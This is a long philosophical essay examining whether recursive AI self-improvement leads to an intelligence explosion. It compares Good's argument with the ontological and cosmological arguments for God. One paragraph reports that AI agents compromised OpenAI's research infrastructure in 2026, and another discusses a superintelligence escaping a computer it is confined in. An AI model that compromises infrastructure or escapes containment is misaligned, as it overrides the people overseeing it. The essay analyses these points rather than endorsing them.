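A machine can help to build a better machine without starting a runaway process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much it would have to help to start one. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. They use "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. They think Good was wrong to treat an explosion as the unquestionable result of machines designing better machines, because improvements may get harder to find or the process may run short of something it needs.

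Their model describes a loop:

1. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so training a system of a given ability takes less computing power.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable.
3. More capable systems add to the research effort.

The loop sustains itself if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1 per cent in the next cycle. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more research effort produces 1 per cent more efficiency in the long run.

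One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's data suggest that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For the loop of AI systems improving AI systems to sustain itself, that increase in score must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

Nobody has measured this last link directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If staff at Anthropic have since become four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent for each point. To average 15 per cent, they would need to have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold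 figure is very likely an overestimate. They add that labour is only one part of research, so faster staff don't speed up everything else to the same degree.

The estimate suggests the loop was not self-sustaining over this period, but an average can hide a recent change. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. For example, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

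Unlike the proportionality thesis, this calculation does not require a ratio scale of intelligence. If Epoch doubled every score on its index, a given gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would add about half as much to research effort, so the strength of the loop would stay the same. The calculation begins and ends with efficiency, which has a natural unit in computing power, and uses capability only as an intermediate step.

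But in that case efficiency accelerates, and capability might not keep up. If capability had a hard ceiling, better algorithms could keep reducing the computing power needed to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unlikely at present, because capability has risen steadily with each doubling of computing power over a very wide range.

Discoveries can make later discoveries easier, even if people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite two earlier studies that estimated the size of this effect from past progress in software and AI, one by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI and the other by Eth and Davidson at the research organisation Forethought. Both groups concluded that this effect isn't enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. A sustained acceleration would then depend on how much AI systems contribute.

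If the loop is below the threshold, growth slows in percentage terms unless people keep adding researchers or computing power. The builder argument could still hold, but the process it describes would take longer.

### From the first steps to later ones

The measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models are better than older ones at several parts of AI development. Within the range tested, this supports the assumption that more capable designers can build better systems. But people directed the research at every stage, so the measurements don't yet include a complete step in the builder argument's series. They also cover little more than a year of models, while Chalmers's argument may need dozens of generations.

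Extending a trend that far is risky. Thorstad notes that a 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth later slowed, and forecasters expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways an acceleration could begin and then stop. One is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training uses equal amounts of computing power for two processes, and AI makes one of them a million times more efficient but can't improve the other. Training would still need half as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Early measurements would show rapid progress on the process that AI can improve, but they wouldn't reveal the limit.

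Some algorithms also work better than others only on a large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If T stays at 10, capability can't rise above 100, however good the algorithms become. Better designers alone would then not be enough, and the series would also need more chips and electricity.

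More capable AI systems earn more money, which companies can spend on computing power for the next ones. This loop could keep AI progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone couldn't. But it depends on investors, power supplies and the people who live near data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

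An acceleration might also stay narrow. Machines could become extremely good at improving algorithms, because they can check the results quickly, but get better only slowly at work where success is hard to measure. This is the gap in Chalmers's argument between the capacity that amplifies itself and the capacities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that helps with everything else.

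People can also choose to interrupt the series, as Chalmers's clause about defeaters allows. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI spent two weeks without running one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. When it further restricted work on its Astra model in August, Astra-class models' use of computing power for this kind of training fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power freed. Restricting one system may therefore redirect the work without reducing it much.

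None of these obstacles is certain to stop an acceleration. Two of the paper's authors write in notes on it for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one obstacle isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid rise in capabilities. They consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model.

Even a well-measured rate of progress may not show whether the effects of an improvement grow or fade over later rounds of development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs the strength of the feedback against the rate at which research gets harder, using a "reproduction number". The effects grow when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

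Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 0.95 times as large. If the first is worth 1 unit, the total after three further rounds is about 3.7, and it will never exceed 20. If the ratio is 1.05 instead, the total after three further rounds is about 4.3, and it will eventually exceed any limit. Measurement error could hide this early difference. Progress can also be fast with a ratio below 1 if people contribute enough research of their own, or slow with a ratio above 1 if the process has only just begun.

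## The comparison with Anselm's ontological argument

Measurements of AI research matter to an argument only if its conclusion depends on what happens in the world. Defenders of the ontological argument claim to need no such evidence, because they infer God's existence from a definition. If Ted Chiang is right to compare Good's argument with this one, Good was trying to infer the existence of a machine in the same way.

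### Anselm's argument

Anselm, a monk who later became archbishop of Canterbury, put forward the first and best-known version in his *Proslogion* of 1078. He was answering the "fool" in the Psalms who says in his heart that there is no God. Anselm takes God to be a being so great that nobody can think of a greater one or, for short, an unsurpassable being. His reasoning in chapter 2, which David Burr translates in Fordham University's *Anselm on God's Existence*, runs roughly as follows:

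1. The fool understands the words "an unsurpassable being".
2. Whatever people understand exists in their minds.
3. So an unsurpassable being exists in the fool's mind.
4. Suppose that it exists only there.
5. The fool can also think of it as existing in reality.
6. Existing in reality is greater than existing only in a mind.
7. So the fool can think of something greater than the unsurpassable being.
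8. But nobody can think of anything greater than an unsurpassable being, so step 4 leads to a contradiction.
9. Therefore, an unsurpassable being exists in reality as well as in the mind.

Anselm illustrates the difference between existing in the mind and existing in reality with the example of a painter, who has a picture in mind before painting it. Once the picture is finished, it exists in both.

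Anselm's argument depends on ranking things by greatness, with what is real above what is only imagined. If the being at the top were imaginary, a real version of it would rank higher, so the imaginary one wouldn't be at the top.

Philosophers disagree about what it means for something to exist in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "the really existent tallest inhabitant of the planet Mars", a phrase people can understand. If understanding a description guaranteed a being with every property in it, we could prove that Mars has inhabitants. Most philosophers, including most who believe in God, think that no known ontological argument gives an unbeliever a reason to change their mind.

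### Chiang's charge

Chiang's essay, published in The New Yorker in March 2021, begins with Anselm and then quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Chiang thinks that in both arguments "a lot of the work is being done by the initial definitions". He thinks people accept these definitions because they look reasonable, but the more closely he examines Good's assumptions, the less plausible he finds an intelligence explosion.

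Chiang concludes only that defining an ultraintelligent machine gives us no good reason to think we can build one. He doesn't claim to have proved that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and he doubts that anyone could. People can reject Good's argument and still expect superintelligence for other reasons, just as Thomas Aquinas rejected Anselm's proof and still believed in God.

He is right about that, because a definition sets the conditions for a word to apply but doesn't show that anything meets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about an argument based on Descartes. If God has every perfection by definition, and existence is a perfection, it follows only that anything that counts as God exists. An atheist can accept this and still say that nothing counts as God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* notes that a definition can sometimes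 prove that something does not exist. For example, there are no square circles, because being square rules out being a circle.

Good's definition has the same limit. It describes what any ultraintelligent machine could do, but doesn't show that there will be one. Good didn't treat it as a reason to expect one. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he wrote that designing such a machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. The paper has about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and nearly forty on meaning, memory and theories of how groups of brain cells work together. His theories may have been wrong, but they were an attempt to work out how to build the machine.

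### The lost island

Anselm's first major critic was Gaunilo, a monk at the abbey of Marmoutier. He imagined hearing about a lost island richer than any inhabited land. He would understand the description, so the island would exist in his mind. By Anselm's reasoning it would also have to exist in reality, since otherwise any real land would be better than it. Gaunilo wrote that it would be foolish to offer or accept this as proof that the island exists.

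A parody like this shows that an argument has gone wrong but not where. A defender of the original argument has to find a premise that is true of God but false of the island.

Gaunilo's lost island parody does not refute what Good wrote. Suppose we define an ultra-island as one that far surpasses every known island in riches. We can infer that anyone who owned an ultra-island would be rich, but not that one exists. Good's reasoning is also conditional, because it describes what an ultraintelligent machine could do if somebody built it. The parody is a valid objection to people who treat a vivid description of superintelligence as a reason to expect it. Gaunilo insisted that Anselm prove that a being greater than all others exists before drawing conclusions from its greatness. We can similarly ask for evidence that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine before we use its abilities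 to predict the future.

Anselm's reply also shows how his argument differs from Good's. He complained that Gaunilo wrote about something "greater than all other things", when he himself had written about something so great that nobody can think of a greater. Anselm admitted that the existence of a thing that is merely greater than all others is harder to prove, because we may still be able to think of it as not existing. Good's machine is merely greater than all people, and it isn't the greatest possible machine, since Good expects it to design better ones. By Anselm's own standard, his method wouldn't prove that Good's machine exists.

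Anselm also argued that nobody can think of an unsurpassable being as having a beginning. But if something doesn't exist and we can think of it as existing, we can also think of it as beginning to exist. He concluded that if we can think of an unsurpassable being as existing, it does exist. This reasoning couldn't apply to a machine, because every machine begins to exist when somebody builds it.

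### Existence as a property

Immanuel Kant famously objected to the claim that existing in reality makes a thing greater. "Being is evidently not a real predicate", he wrote, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A predicate is something we say about a thing. Saying that God is omnipotent adds to the description of God, whereas saying that God exists claims only that something fits that description.

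The philosopher Norman Malcolm made a related point about houses. A future house will be better if it has insulation, but it makes little sense to say that it will be better if it exists.

Kant's objection doesn't apply to Good's definition, which covers only what the machine can do. It would apply if, for example, we defined a "real ultraintelligent machine" as one that surpasses people and also exists. We could then say that a real ultraintelligent machine exists by definition, but we would be no closer to having one.

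Some philosophers reject Kant's view and think that existence is a property. Even if they are right, the argument from the definition fails. If existence is part of what "God" means, it follows only that anything that counts as God exists, which leaves open whether anything does count as God.

### The fastest wheel

Gottfried Leibniz objected in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684) that the ontological argument shows only that if God is possible, God exists. A definition can hide a contradiction even if we understand every word, and then nothing can fit it. His example was the fastest possible motion. If the rim of a wheel moved at that speed, the end of a spoke extended past the rim would move faster, so the rim's motion would not be the fastest possible.

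Modern physics undermines this example. If the rim is already moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a spoke twice as long can't turn with it, because its end would have to move at 180 per cent. Leibniz assumed that a faster motion is always possible, much as the no-top premise assumes that a greater intelligence is always possible. His assumption was a claim about physics, and it turned out to be false, though it must have seemed obvious.

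Good's definition fails Leibniz's test if we take it literally. Noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity, and a person can play it perfectly. No machine can far surpass that person at it, so no machine can far surpass people at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" removes the contradiction by allowing exceptions. Good's argument then requires that machine design not be one of them, which is a reasonable assumption because people are nowhere near designing machines perfectly.

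Leibniz wanted more from a definition than a list of features. He called a definition nominal if it only lets us recognise a thing, and real if it also lets us show that the thing is possible. We can know that something is possible by finding that it exists. We can also know this by understanding how it could be produced, which is why he considered causal definitions especially useful.

Good's definition is nominal, meaning that it would help us recognise an ultraintelligent machine but doesn't explain how to make one. Programs that beat every human at chess show that a machine can far surpass people at one activity. Nobody has yet built a machine that does so at virtually everything, so we don't yet know from experience that such a machine is possible. A full account of how to make one would amount to a working design, while a partial account, such as Good's theory of memory and meaning,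 could at most make the possibility more plausible.

Possibility matters much more in arguments about God than in arguments about machines. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga defined a maximally great being as one that would be all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect however the world had turned out. If such a being is possible, it exists in every possible world, including this one.

However, similar reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. If it is possible that no maximally great being exists, then none does, because such a being would exist in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the symmetry problem. Without further argument, we have no more reason to accept one premise than the other.

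This problem doesn't arise for Good's machine, because people may be able to build one and yet never do so.

### Greatness without a maximum

Defenders of Anselm often reply to Gaunilo that the greatest possible island makes no sense. Plantinga argued that any island would be better with more palm trees. Knowledge seems different, because nobody could know more than every truth. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics*, Leibniz says that a property is a perfection only if it has a highest degree. Numerical size isn't a perfection, because there is no largest number, but he saw nothing impossible about the greatest knowledge.

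This reply to Gaunilo isn't conclusive, because beyond some point more palm trees would overcrowd the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also offers a parody that avoids the problem by using a test with a maximum score. Anselm's reasoning would imply that somebody must have achieved the highest conceivable score on the test, but nobody would accept that conclusion.

The philosopher C. D. Broad used the point about maximums against Anselm. No proper fraction can exceed 1, but length, temperature and pain seem to have no highest degree. If any property that makes a being great also has no highest degree, the phrase "the greatest possible being" describes nothing.

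This objection could defeat Anselm's argument, which depends on a greatest possible being, but it can't defeat Good's, since he needs only something far more intelligent than people. The idea that there is always a greater intelligence conflicts with Anselm's reasoning, because if we can always think of a more intelligent mind, no mind is unsurpassable in intelligence. The nearest thing to Anselm's being in the theory of AI is AIXI, which has the highest possible score by construction, although no computer could run it.

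Broad added that even properties with maximums may be incompatible. Suppose there are only three good properties, and having any two rules out the third. There would then be three possible beings, each with two of the properties, and nothing could be superior to any of them. In the language of orders, all three would be maximal and none would be the greatest. Justice and mercy may conflict if perfect justice means giving people exactly what they deserve and mercy means punishing some of them less.

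Conflicts between abilities would make it harder to build Good's machine but needn't rule it out. Suppose a machine can score up to 10 on each of three tasks, but its scores can't total more than 20. No machine can then get full marks on all three. But if people score 4 on each task, a machine that scores 7, 7 and 6 beats them on every one. Good's argument would fail only if the conflict were much more severe. If the scores couldn't total more than 12, for example, no machine could beat people at every task.

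### A claim about cause and effect

If Anselm's argument worked, it would show that God exists whatever anyone, including the fool, thinks or does. Good's claim is about what would follow if people built a certain machine.

Evidence can count for or against a claim like Good's, that there would be an intelligence explosion. If new AI systems were far better than old ones at mathematics and writing but no better at designing AI systems, we would have reason to doubt it. So far, newer models have been better at several parts of AI development, which gives his claim some support. No measurement could count for or against Anselm's conclusion in this way, because he argued that God's non-existence is unthinkable.

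Good had already made his claim without the definition. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that "once a machine is designed that is good enough", people can put it to work designing an even better one. This suggests that the later definition was a convenient way to present the idea rather than its source. Anselm, by contrast, could avoid defining the word "God", but he would still need the idea of an unsurpassable being to reach the contradiction.

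The 1959 version has its own weakness, because it doesn't say what the machine has to be "good enough" to do. If it has to be good enough to design a better machine, the claim is trivially true. The claim is informative only if we can say in advance, without mentioning machine design, how capable the machine has to be.

Chiang also made a forecast in March 2021, two years before OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that people were "a long way off" from creating even one AI equivalent to a human, and that there would be no last invention for the foreseeable future. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics and taken over part of the work of AI research, so his estimate needs updating. His point about definitions isn't affected, because it doesn't depend on how close anyone is to building such a machine.

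### What the definition includes

Chiang's charge fairly describes one step in Good's argument, the inference that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in "all" intellectual activities, so the inference follows from his definition rather than from anything discovered about intelligent machines.

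A machine that far surpassed people at mathematics, medicine, law and everything else except designing machines would not be a counterexample to Good's claim, because it would not meet his definition of ultraintelligent. The same is true of any machine that was bad at design, so no machine could be a counterexample to this step.

If we left machine design out of the definition, the claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be good at design would be informative, and it could be false. Good's definition includes design, so that uncertainty is instead part of the question of whether anyone will build the machine.

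Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will build a machine that far surpasses people at all activities other than design, and a 60 per cent chance that such a machine, if built, would also surpass them at design.

| Definition | Chance that somebody builds the machine | Chance that it surpasses people at design | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes design | 30% | 100% | 30% |
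| Leaves design out | 50% | 60% | 30% |

With Good's definition, the inference about design is certain, but the machine is less likely to exist. Anyone who took the 100 per cent from one row and the 50 per cent from the other would overestimate the chance of reaching an ultraintelligent designer. This mistake is easy to make when reading Good's passage, because it includes the inference about design but omits the difficulty of building the machine.

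Chiang discusses a second difficulty with the word "all" in the same essay. Software is easier to optimise when its makers know exactly what it is for. Halide, for example, is a programming language for image processing, and a Halide compiler can produce code as good as or better than a human programmer's. But it can't compile itself, because the language lacks features that a compiler needs. Chiang asks how far anyone can optimise a system for every possible situation, including new ones. He accepts that some improvement is possible, but wants better evidence for unlimited improvement than success at specialised tasks. Good's definition assumes a machine that is already general, so someone has to make it general before his argument starts.

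In another respect, Good's definition is too weak for his argument. He compares his machine with "any man however clever", but large organisations, not individuals, design AI systems. Suppose that a thousand engineers designed the first ultraintelligent machine and that it can do the work of twenty of them. It would far surpass any one engineer but couldn't match the whole team, so it might be unable to design a better machine.

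Copying the machine might solve this problem. Fifty copies could do the work of the thousand engineers if there were enough computers to run them. Chiang is more pessimistic. Since only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, he suggests that developers might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one good physicist. But they could then copy that AI, which nobody can do with a person.

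His stronger argument is that innovation needs many people with different ideas. James Watson and Francis Crick stayed active for decades after they published the structure of DNA in 1953, but other scientists invented the methods for sequencing and copying it. Identical copies of one machine might all miss the same ideas, so a thousand copies could innovate less than a thousand different people. Developers might avoid this by training the copies differently.

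None of this shows whether the series continues after the first machine, a question Good's definition doesn't cover. Chiang's examples of the plateau in IQ and the self-compiling compiler are about that question. They are objections to the builder premise and the size premise, and they would be just as strong if Good had given no definition.

### An explosion of machine tools

Chiang accepts that "simple tools make it possible to create complex ones," and he counts Arabic numerals and calculus among these tools. Someone who multiplies with Arabic numerals will beat an equally intelligent person who uses Roman ones. In his view, human civilisation improves itself in this way even though individuals don't become more intelligent.

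A parody about tools tests Good's reasoning better than one about an island, because it involves one thing making the next. Machine tools, such as lathes, cut metal into precise shapes and can make parts for other machine tools. Like Chalmers's superteacher, the parody copies Good's passage step by step.

| | Good's argument | The parody |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities | An ultraprecise tool far surpasses every existing tool at all metal cutting |
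| Link | Designing machines is an intellectual activity | Making parts for machine tools is metal cutting |
| Next step | It could design even better machines | It could make even more precise tools |
| Conclusion | An intelligence explosion | A precision explosion |

The definition and the link are harmless, but the next step is doubtful. An ultraprecise tool could make more precise parts than other tools can, but not necessarily parts more precise than its own. If a lathe copies its errors into the parts it cuts and adds a few new ones, those parts will always be slightly less precise than its own. To make a better lathe, toolmakers have to do something the lathe can't, such as measure each part and polish away the errors. They could have made the first ultraprecise tool this way, but the tool couldn't make its successor this way.

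Good has an answer to this version, because his machine would surpass people at everything they did to create it. A fair parody would have to replace the tool with an automatic workshop that far surpasses toolmakers at all their work, including measuring parts and inventing ways to correct errors. It is much easier to believe that this workshop could build a more precise workshop.

Even so, a precision explosion doesn't follow. Suppose the first workshop makes parts with errors of 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and vibration makes errors below 4 micrometres impossible. If each new workshop halves the error above that limit, the errors are 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on. Every workshop builds a more precise one, but none is more than two and a half times as precise as the first.

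Now suppose that vibration isn't a problem and the errors halve each time. After 15 generations, the errors are about a third of a nanometre, roughly the width of a metal atom. The series has to stop around there, because nobody can cut away part of an atom. But by then the latest workshop is more than 32,000 times as precise as the first, which could reasonably count as an explosion.

The definition and the link are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which would happen. The parody exposes the size premise, that the improvements add up to a very large one. Gaunilo chose a conclusion that everyone would reject, but a precision explosion isn't absurd. Whether one is possible depends on vibration, heat and the size of atoms, and an engineer would have to investigate these before predicting how far the series could go.

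## The comparison with arguments from degrees and from first causes

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas rejected Anselm's proof of God's existence, which began with a definition, and gave five arguments that began with things anyone can observe. The fourth of these Five Ways ranks things by goodness, and the first three follow chains in which one thing depends on another. Arguments for superintelligence also use rankings and chains, so they may share the faults of Aquinas's arguments even if they don't share those of Anselm's.

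### From better to best

Marion (2026), in *The Axiom of Choice*, quotes the Fourth Way in full. In outline, Aquinas argues:

1. Some things are better, truer or nobler than others.
2. Things have more or less of a property according to how near they come to whatever has the most of it. For example, things are hotter the nearer they come to the hottest thing.
3. So something is the best, truest and noblest of all things.
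4. Whatever has the most of a property causes it in everything else that has it, as fire, the hottest thing, makes other things hot.
5. So something causes the existence and goodness of everything else, and people call it God.

Step 2 is false of many properties, because a comparison doesn't need a maximum. We can tell that a bus is longer than a bicycle by putting them side by side, without knowing of a longest thing, and there may be no longest possible thing.

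If there are only finitely many things and we can rank them all, at least one must rank highest. But it may not be very good, just as the tallest tree in a small wood can be quite short.

Some comparisons do depend on an extreme. One object is colder than another if it is nearer to absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Physicists have cooled atoms to within a billionth of a degree of absolute zero, but the laws of thermodynamics prevent anything from reaching it. So a comparison can depend on an extreme that nothing reaches.

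Defenders of Aquinas often reply that he meant only properties such as goodness and being, which limited things receive from something that has them without limit. This would exclude length and temperature. But then the conclusion depends on a theory about where goodness comes from, and ranking things by degree adds little support.

Step 4 fails even for heat. Rubbing your hands together warms them even though nothing hotter is heating them. Similarly, the tallest person in the world doesn't make anyone else tall.

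Arguments for superintelligence don't need either step, because they require a machine far more intelligent than people, not the most intelligent machine possible. Step 4 would count against the builder argument. If intelligence always came from whatever had the most of it, people could never make anything more intelligent than themselves. Alexander proved something like this for idealised agents that know their creations are truthful, but it isn't a general rule, since evolution produced people without having any intelligence.

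Some popular accounts of superintelligence do start with a machine that surpasses people and end with one that is limitless or knows everything, as if that were the natural end of the scale. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, comes close to this when he matches the powers of a superintelligence with the traditional attributes of God. He writes that its "technological omnipotence" will by definition be neither narrow nor limited, by which he means that people will perceive its power as unlimited. A cheap calculator has this kind of power for arithmetic, because nobody checks its multiplication. Uyar accepts that no machine could have unlimited power. He worries that people will treat a superintelligence as infallible and stop questioning its decisions, which could happen however limited it was.

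The difference between "more" and "most" matters when people argue about what a superintelligence could do. A machine that knew everything would know how to escape from any computer people locked it in, if there were a way out, but a machine that merely knew far more than people might not find it. No computer could know everything, since no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

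### Zorn's lemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmological Argument*, a cosmological argument starts from facts about the universe, such as that things depend on causes, and infers that a unique being caused or sustains it. Aquinas's Second Way is a well-known example. Aquinas argues that nothing causes itself, so causes form series, and that removing a cause removes its effects. So without a first cause, there would be no later causes and no effects. Since there are effects, he concludes that there must be a first cause.

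The usual objection is that a series can go back forever. Every member would then have a cause, and none would be missing. The philosopher Eric Steinhart (2010), in *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, notes that Aquinas allowed some series of this kind. For example, Abraham begets Isaac and Isaac begets Jacob, but Abraham needn't do anything when Jacob is born. Aquinas ruled out an endless series only where all the causes act at once, as when a man pushes a stick that pushes a stone.

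In *God Exists!* (1987), the logician Robert Meyer replaced Aquinas's reasoning with Zorn's lemma, a mathematical theorem about partial orders. A chain is a set of items from the order in which, for any two, one is above the other. An upper bound is an item in the order at least as high as every member of the chain. According to the lemma, if every chain has an upper bound, the order has at least one maximal element, with nothing above it.

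To see why, suppose we start at any item in the order and keep moving to a higher one until we reach a maximal item, which has nothing above it. If we take infinitely many steps without reaching one, the items visited form a chain, so some item is at least as high as all of them, and we can continue from there. We never return to an item we have left, so we must eventually run out of items, and we can stop only at a maximal one.

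The climb may require infinitely many choices of where to go next. Mathematicians therefore rely on the axiom of choice, which permits such choices even when there is no rule for making them. Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. The rule for shoes could be to take the left one from each pair, but no such rule works for socks because the two in a pair are alike. The axiom was once very controversial, but most mathematicians now accept it.

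Meyer ranks everything that exists by putting causes above their effects. His main premise is that every chain of causes has an upper bound. Zorn's lemma then implies that there is at least one thing that nothing else caused.

### What Meyer's premise assumes

The premise that every chain has a bound is much stronger than the idea that everything has a cause. If events are numbered ..., −3, −2, −1, and each causes the next, then every event has a cause but the chain has no first member. Meyer's premise also requires something further that caused the entire chain.

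This is plausible for some endless chains. Suppose a ball starts rolling at noon. Its position one second after noon depends on its position half a second after noon, which depends on its position a quarter of a second after noon, and so on. This chain has no first member, but the ball's position at noon is a cause of every position in it.

But suppose that the universe has always existed, and that its state each year caused its state the next. No year comes before all the others, so only something outside the series of years could have caused the whole chain. Somebody who thinks the universe may have had an endless past without any such cause will reject the premise, and Zorn's lemma gives them no reason to accept it. Marion agrees that the argument doesn't rest mainly on the mathematics. He thinks the mathematics is useful because it makes the argument valid and shows exactly what the world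 would have to be like for the premises to be true.

The lemma also guarantees only a maximal element, which needn't be unique. If one uncaused thing started some chains and another started the rest, both would be maximal. As Marion points out, the argument is compatible with many gods.

An extra assumption would rule this out. Suppose that for any two things, something is at least as high as both. If there were two uncaused things, something would be at least as high as each. Since nothing is above either, that something would have to be identical to both, so the two would be the same thing. But the premise about chains doesn't imply this assumption, so a believer in one God would need a separate argument for it.

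Even a unique first cause might be nothing like a god. It could be the first state of the universe. In *Koons' Cosmological Argument*, the philosopher Graham Oppy calls the gap between a necessary first cause and God "familiar" and finds many difficulties in one attempt to bridge part of it.

### The lemma applied to minds

Marion thinks Zorn's lemma can also support the Fourth Way, by providing something that has a property to the highest degree. This works only if every chain has an upper bound. The lengths of one metre, two metres, three metres and so on form a chain with no upper bound. If goodness is like length in this respect, the lemma doesn't apply to it.

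By Zorn's lemma, if we rank minds by intelligence and every chain of minds has an upper bound, then at least one mind has none above it. This contradicts the claim that there is always a greater intelligence, so the lemma can't support that claim. Anyone who accepts the claim has to say that some chain of minds has no upper bound.

| What we rank | Does every chain have an upper bound? | What follows |
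|---|---|---|
| Minds that exist today | Yes, because there are finitely many | At least one is unsurpassed, and it could be human |
| Minds that a fixed amount of matter and energy could form | Yes, for the same reason | At least one is unsurpassed, at an unknown level |
| Computable predictors, by the sequences they learn | No, because each has a better one | The lemma doesn't apply |

In the last row, Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor ranks above all the others, but it isn't an upper bound, because an upper bound has to belong to the order.

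Where the lemma applies, it doesn't establish how intelligent a maximal mind would be. If people were the most intelligent beings that physics allowed, the order of possible minds would still have a maximal element, namely people. There could also be several maximal minds, each best at different things. So an argument like Meyer's can't replace evidence for the room premise.

### Backwards and forwards

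First-cause arguments such as Aquinas's start with something that exists now and go back through its causes, while the builder argument starts with people and goes forward through machines that don't exist yet.

An endless series is a problem for Aquinas because his argument requires a first member. The builder argument already has a first member and doesn't need a last, so its series can be endless. Meyer's argument requires every chain to have a bound, whereas a low bound on the series of machines would defeat the builder argument.

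It is also easier to infer the past of a series than its future. Each of your ancestors must have had a child, however unlikely that was at the time, or you wouldn't exist. But this doesn't show that you will have a child, let alone descendants in a hundred generations. When Aquinas reasons from an effect to its cause, he can take it for granted that the cause produced the effect. The builder argument is a forecast, and each machine might fail to build the next or might never try.

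### A ranking of designers

Steinhart combines a ranking of minds with a first-cause argument. He starts from Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost no civilisations at the human level survive to become far more advanced.
- Almost no advanced civilisations run simulations of people like their ancestors.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

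Bostrom suggests giving the three possibilities roughly equal probabilities, and doesn't claim that we live in a simulation. Steinhart is concerned with what the argument implies about God, not with whether it is a good one.

Suppose that a more intelligent civilisation designed our universe and runs it on a computer. Steinhart reasons that whatever makes this plausible for our universe makes it equally plausible for theirs, so they too live in a simulation designed by a still more intelligent civilisation. Any particular number of levels would seem arbitrary, so he supposes that the series never ends and every designer has a more intelligent designer.

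The series by itself doesn't contain a greatest designer, so Steinhart adds one by a separate rule. He bases this rule on an argument by Leibniz, who imagined a geometry book that had always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. We could explain any copy by the one before it, but not why there were such books at all. Steinhart argues similarly that the best explanation for an endless series of finite computers is an infinite computer outside the series, which he identifies with God.

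Such a computer, unlike any finite computer in the series, could finish infinitely many steps in a finite time by taking half as long over each step as over the one before.

Steinhart also uses the series as a model of arguments from degrees of perfection, including the Fourth Way. He counts one computer as more perfect than another if it can simulate the other but not vice versa. This avoids the vagueness of "better" and "nobler", but a precise ranking need not have a top. Without the added rule, the computers could go on getting more powerful forever, like the whole numbers, with no infinite computer beyond them. Steinhart's rule therefore serves the same purpose as Meyer's premise about bounds.

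Leibniz's reasoning doesn't depend on a ranking either, since the copies of his geometry book are all alike. If a series needs an outside explanation, it needs one whether or not its members get more intelligent.

There is also reason to doubt that the series is endless. Suppose each universe in it has a 90 per cent chance of being a simulation. The chance that 50 in a row are simulations is then about half of one per cent, and the chance of an endless series is zero. So reasoning that is equally strong at every level supports an endless series only if it is conclusive. Bostrom allows for a fundamental level that nobody is simulating.

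The levels may not be similar enough for the same reasoning to apply to each. According to *We are probably not Sims*, a computer in our universe couldn't simulate a similar universe in fine detail. A universe that contained a simulation of ours would have to differ greatly from ours in size and information content, so it is hard to infer anything about it from our own.

In Steinhart's series, the more intelligent civilisation always comes first and creates the less intelligent one. If the series exists, it shows that great minds can make lesser ones. The builder argument also involves ever more intelligent designers, but it requires lesser minds to make greater ones, so the series does not support it. Steinhart recognises this limit and writes that "working backwards does not easily allow us to work forwards". He adds that it would be nice to have arguments for God that make progress in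 the forward direction.

### Whether the belief is religious

Some critics make a broader comparison. They say that belief in superintelligence is religious in form, whatever argument people give for it.

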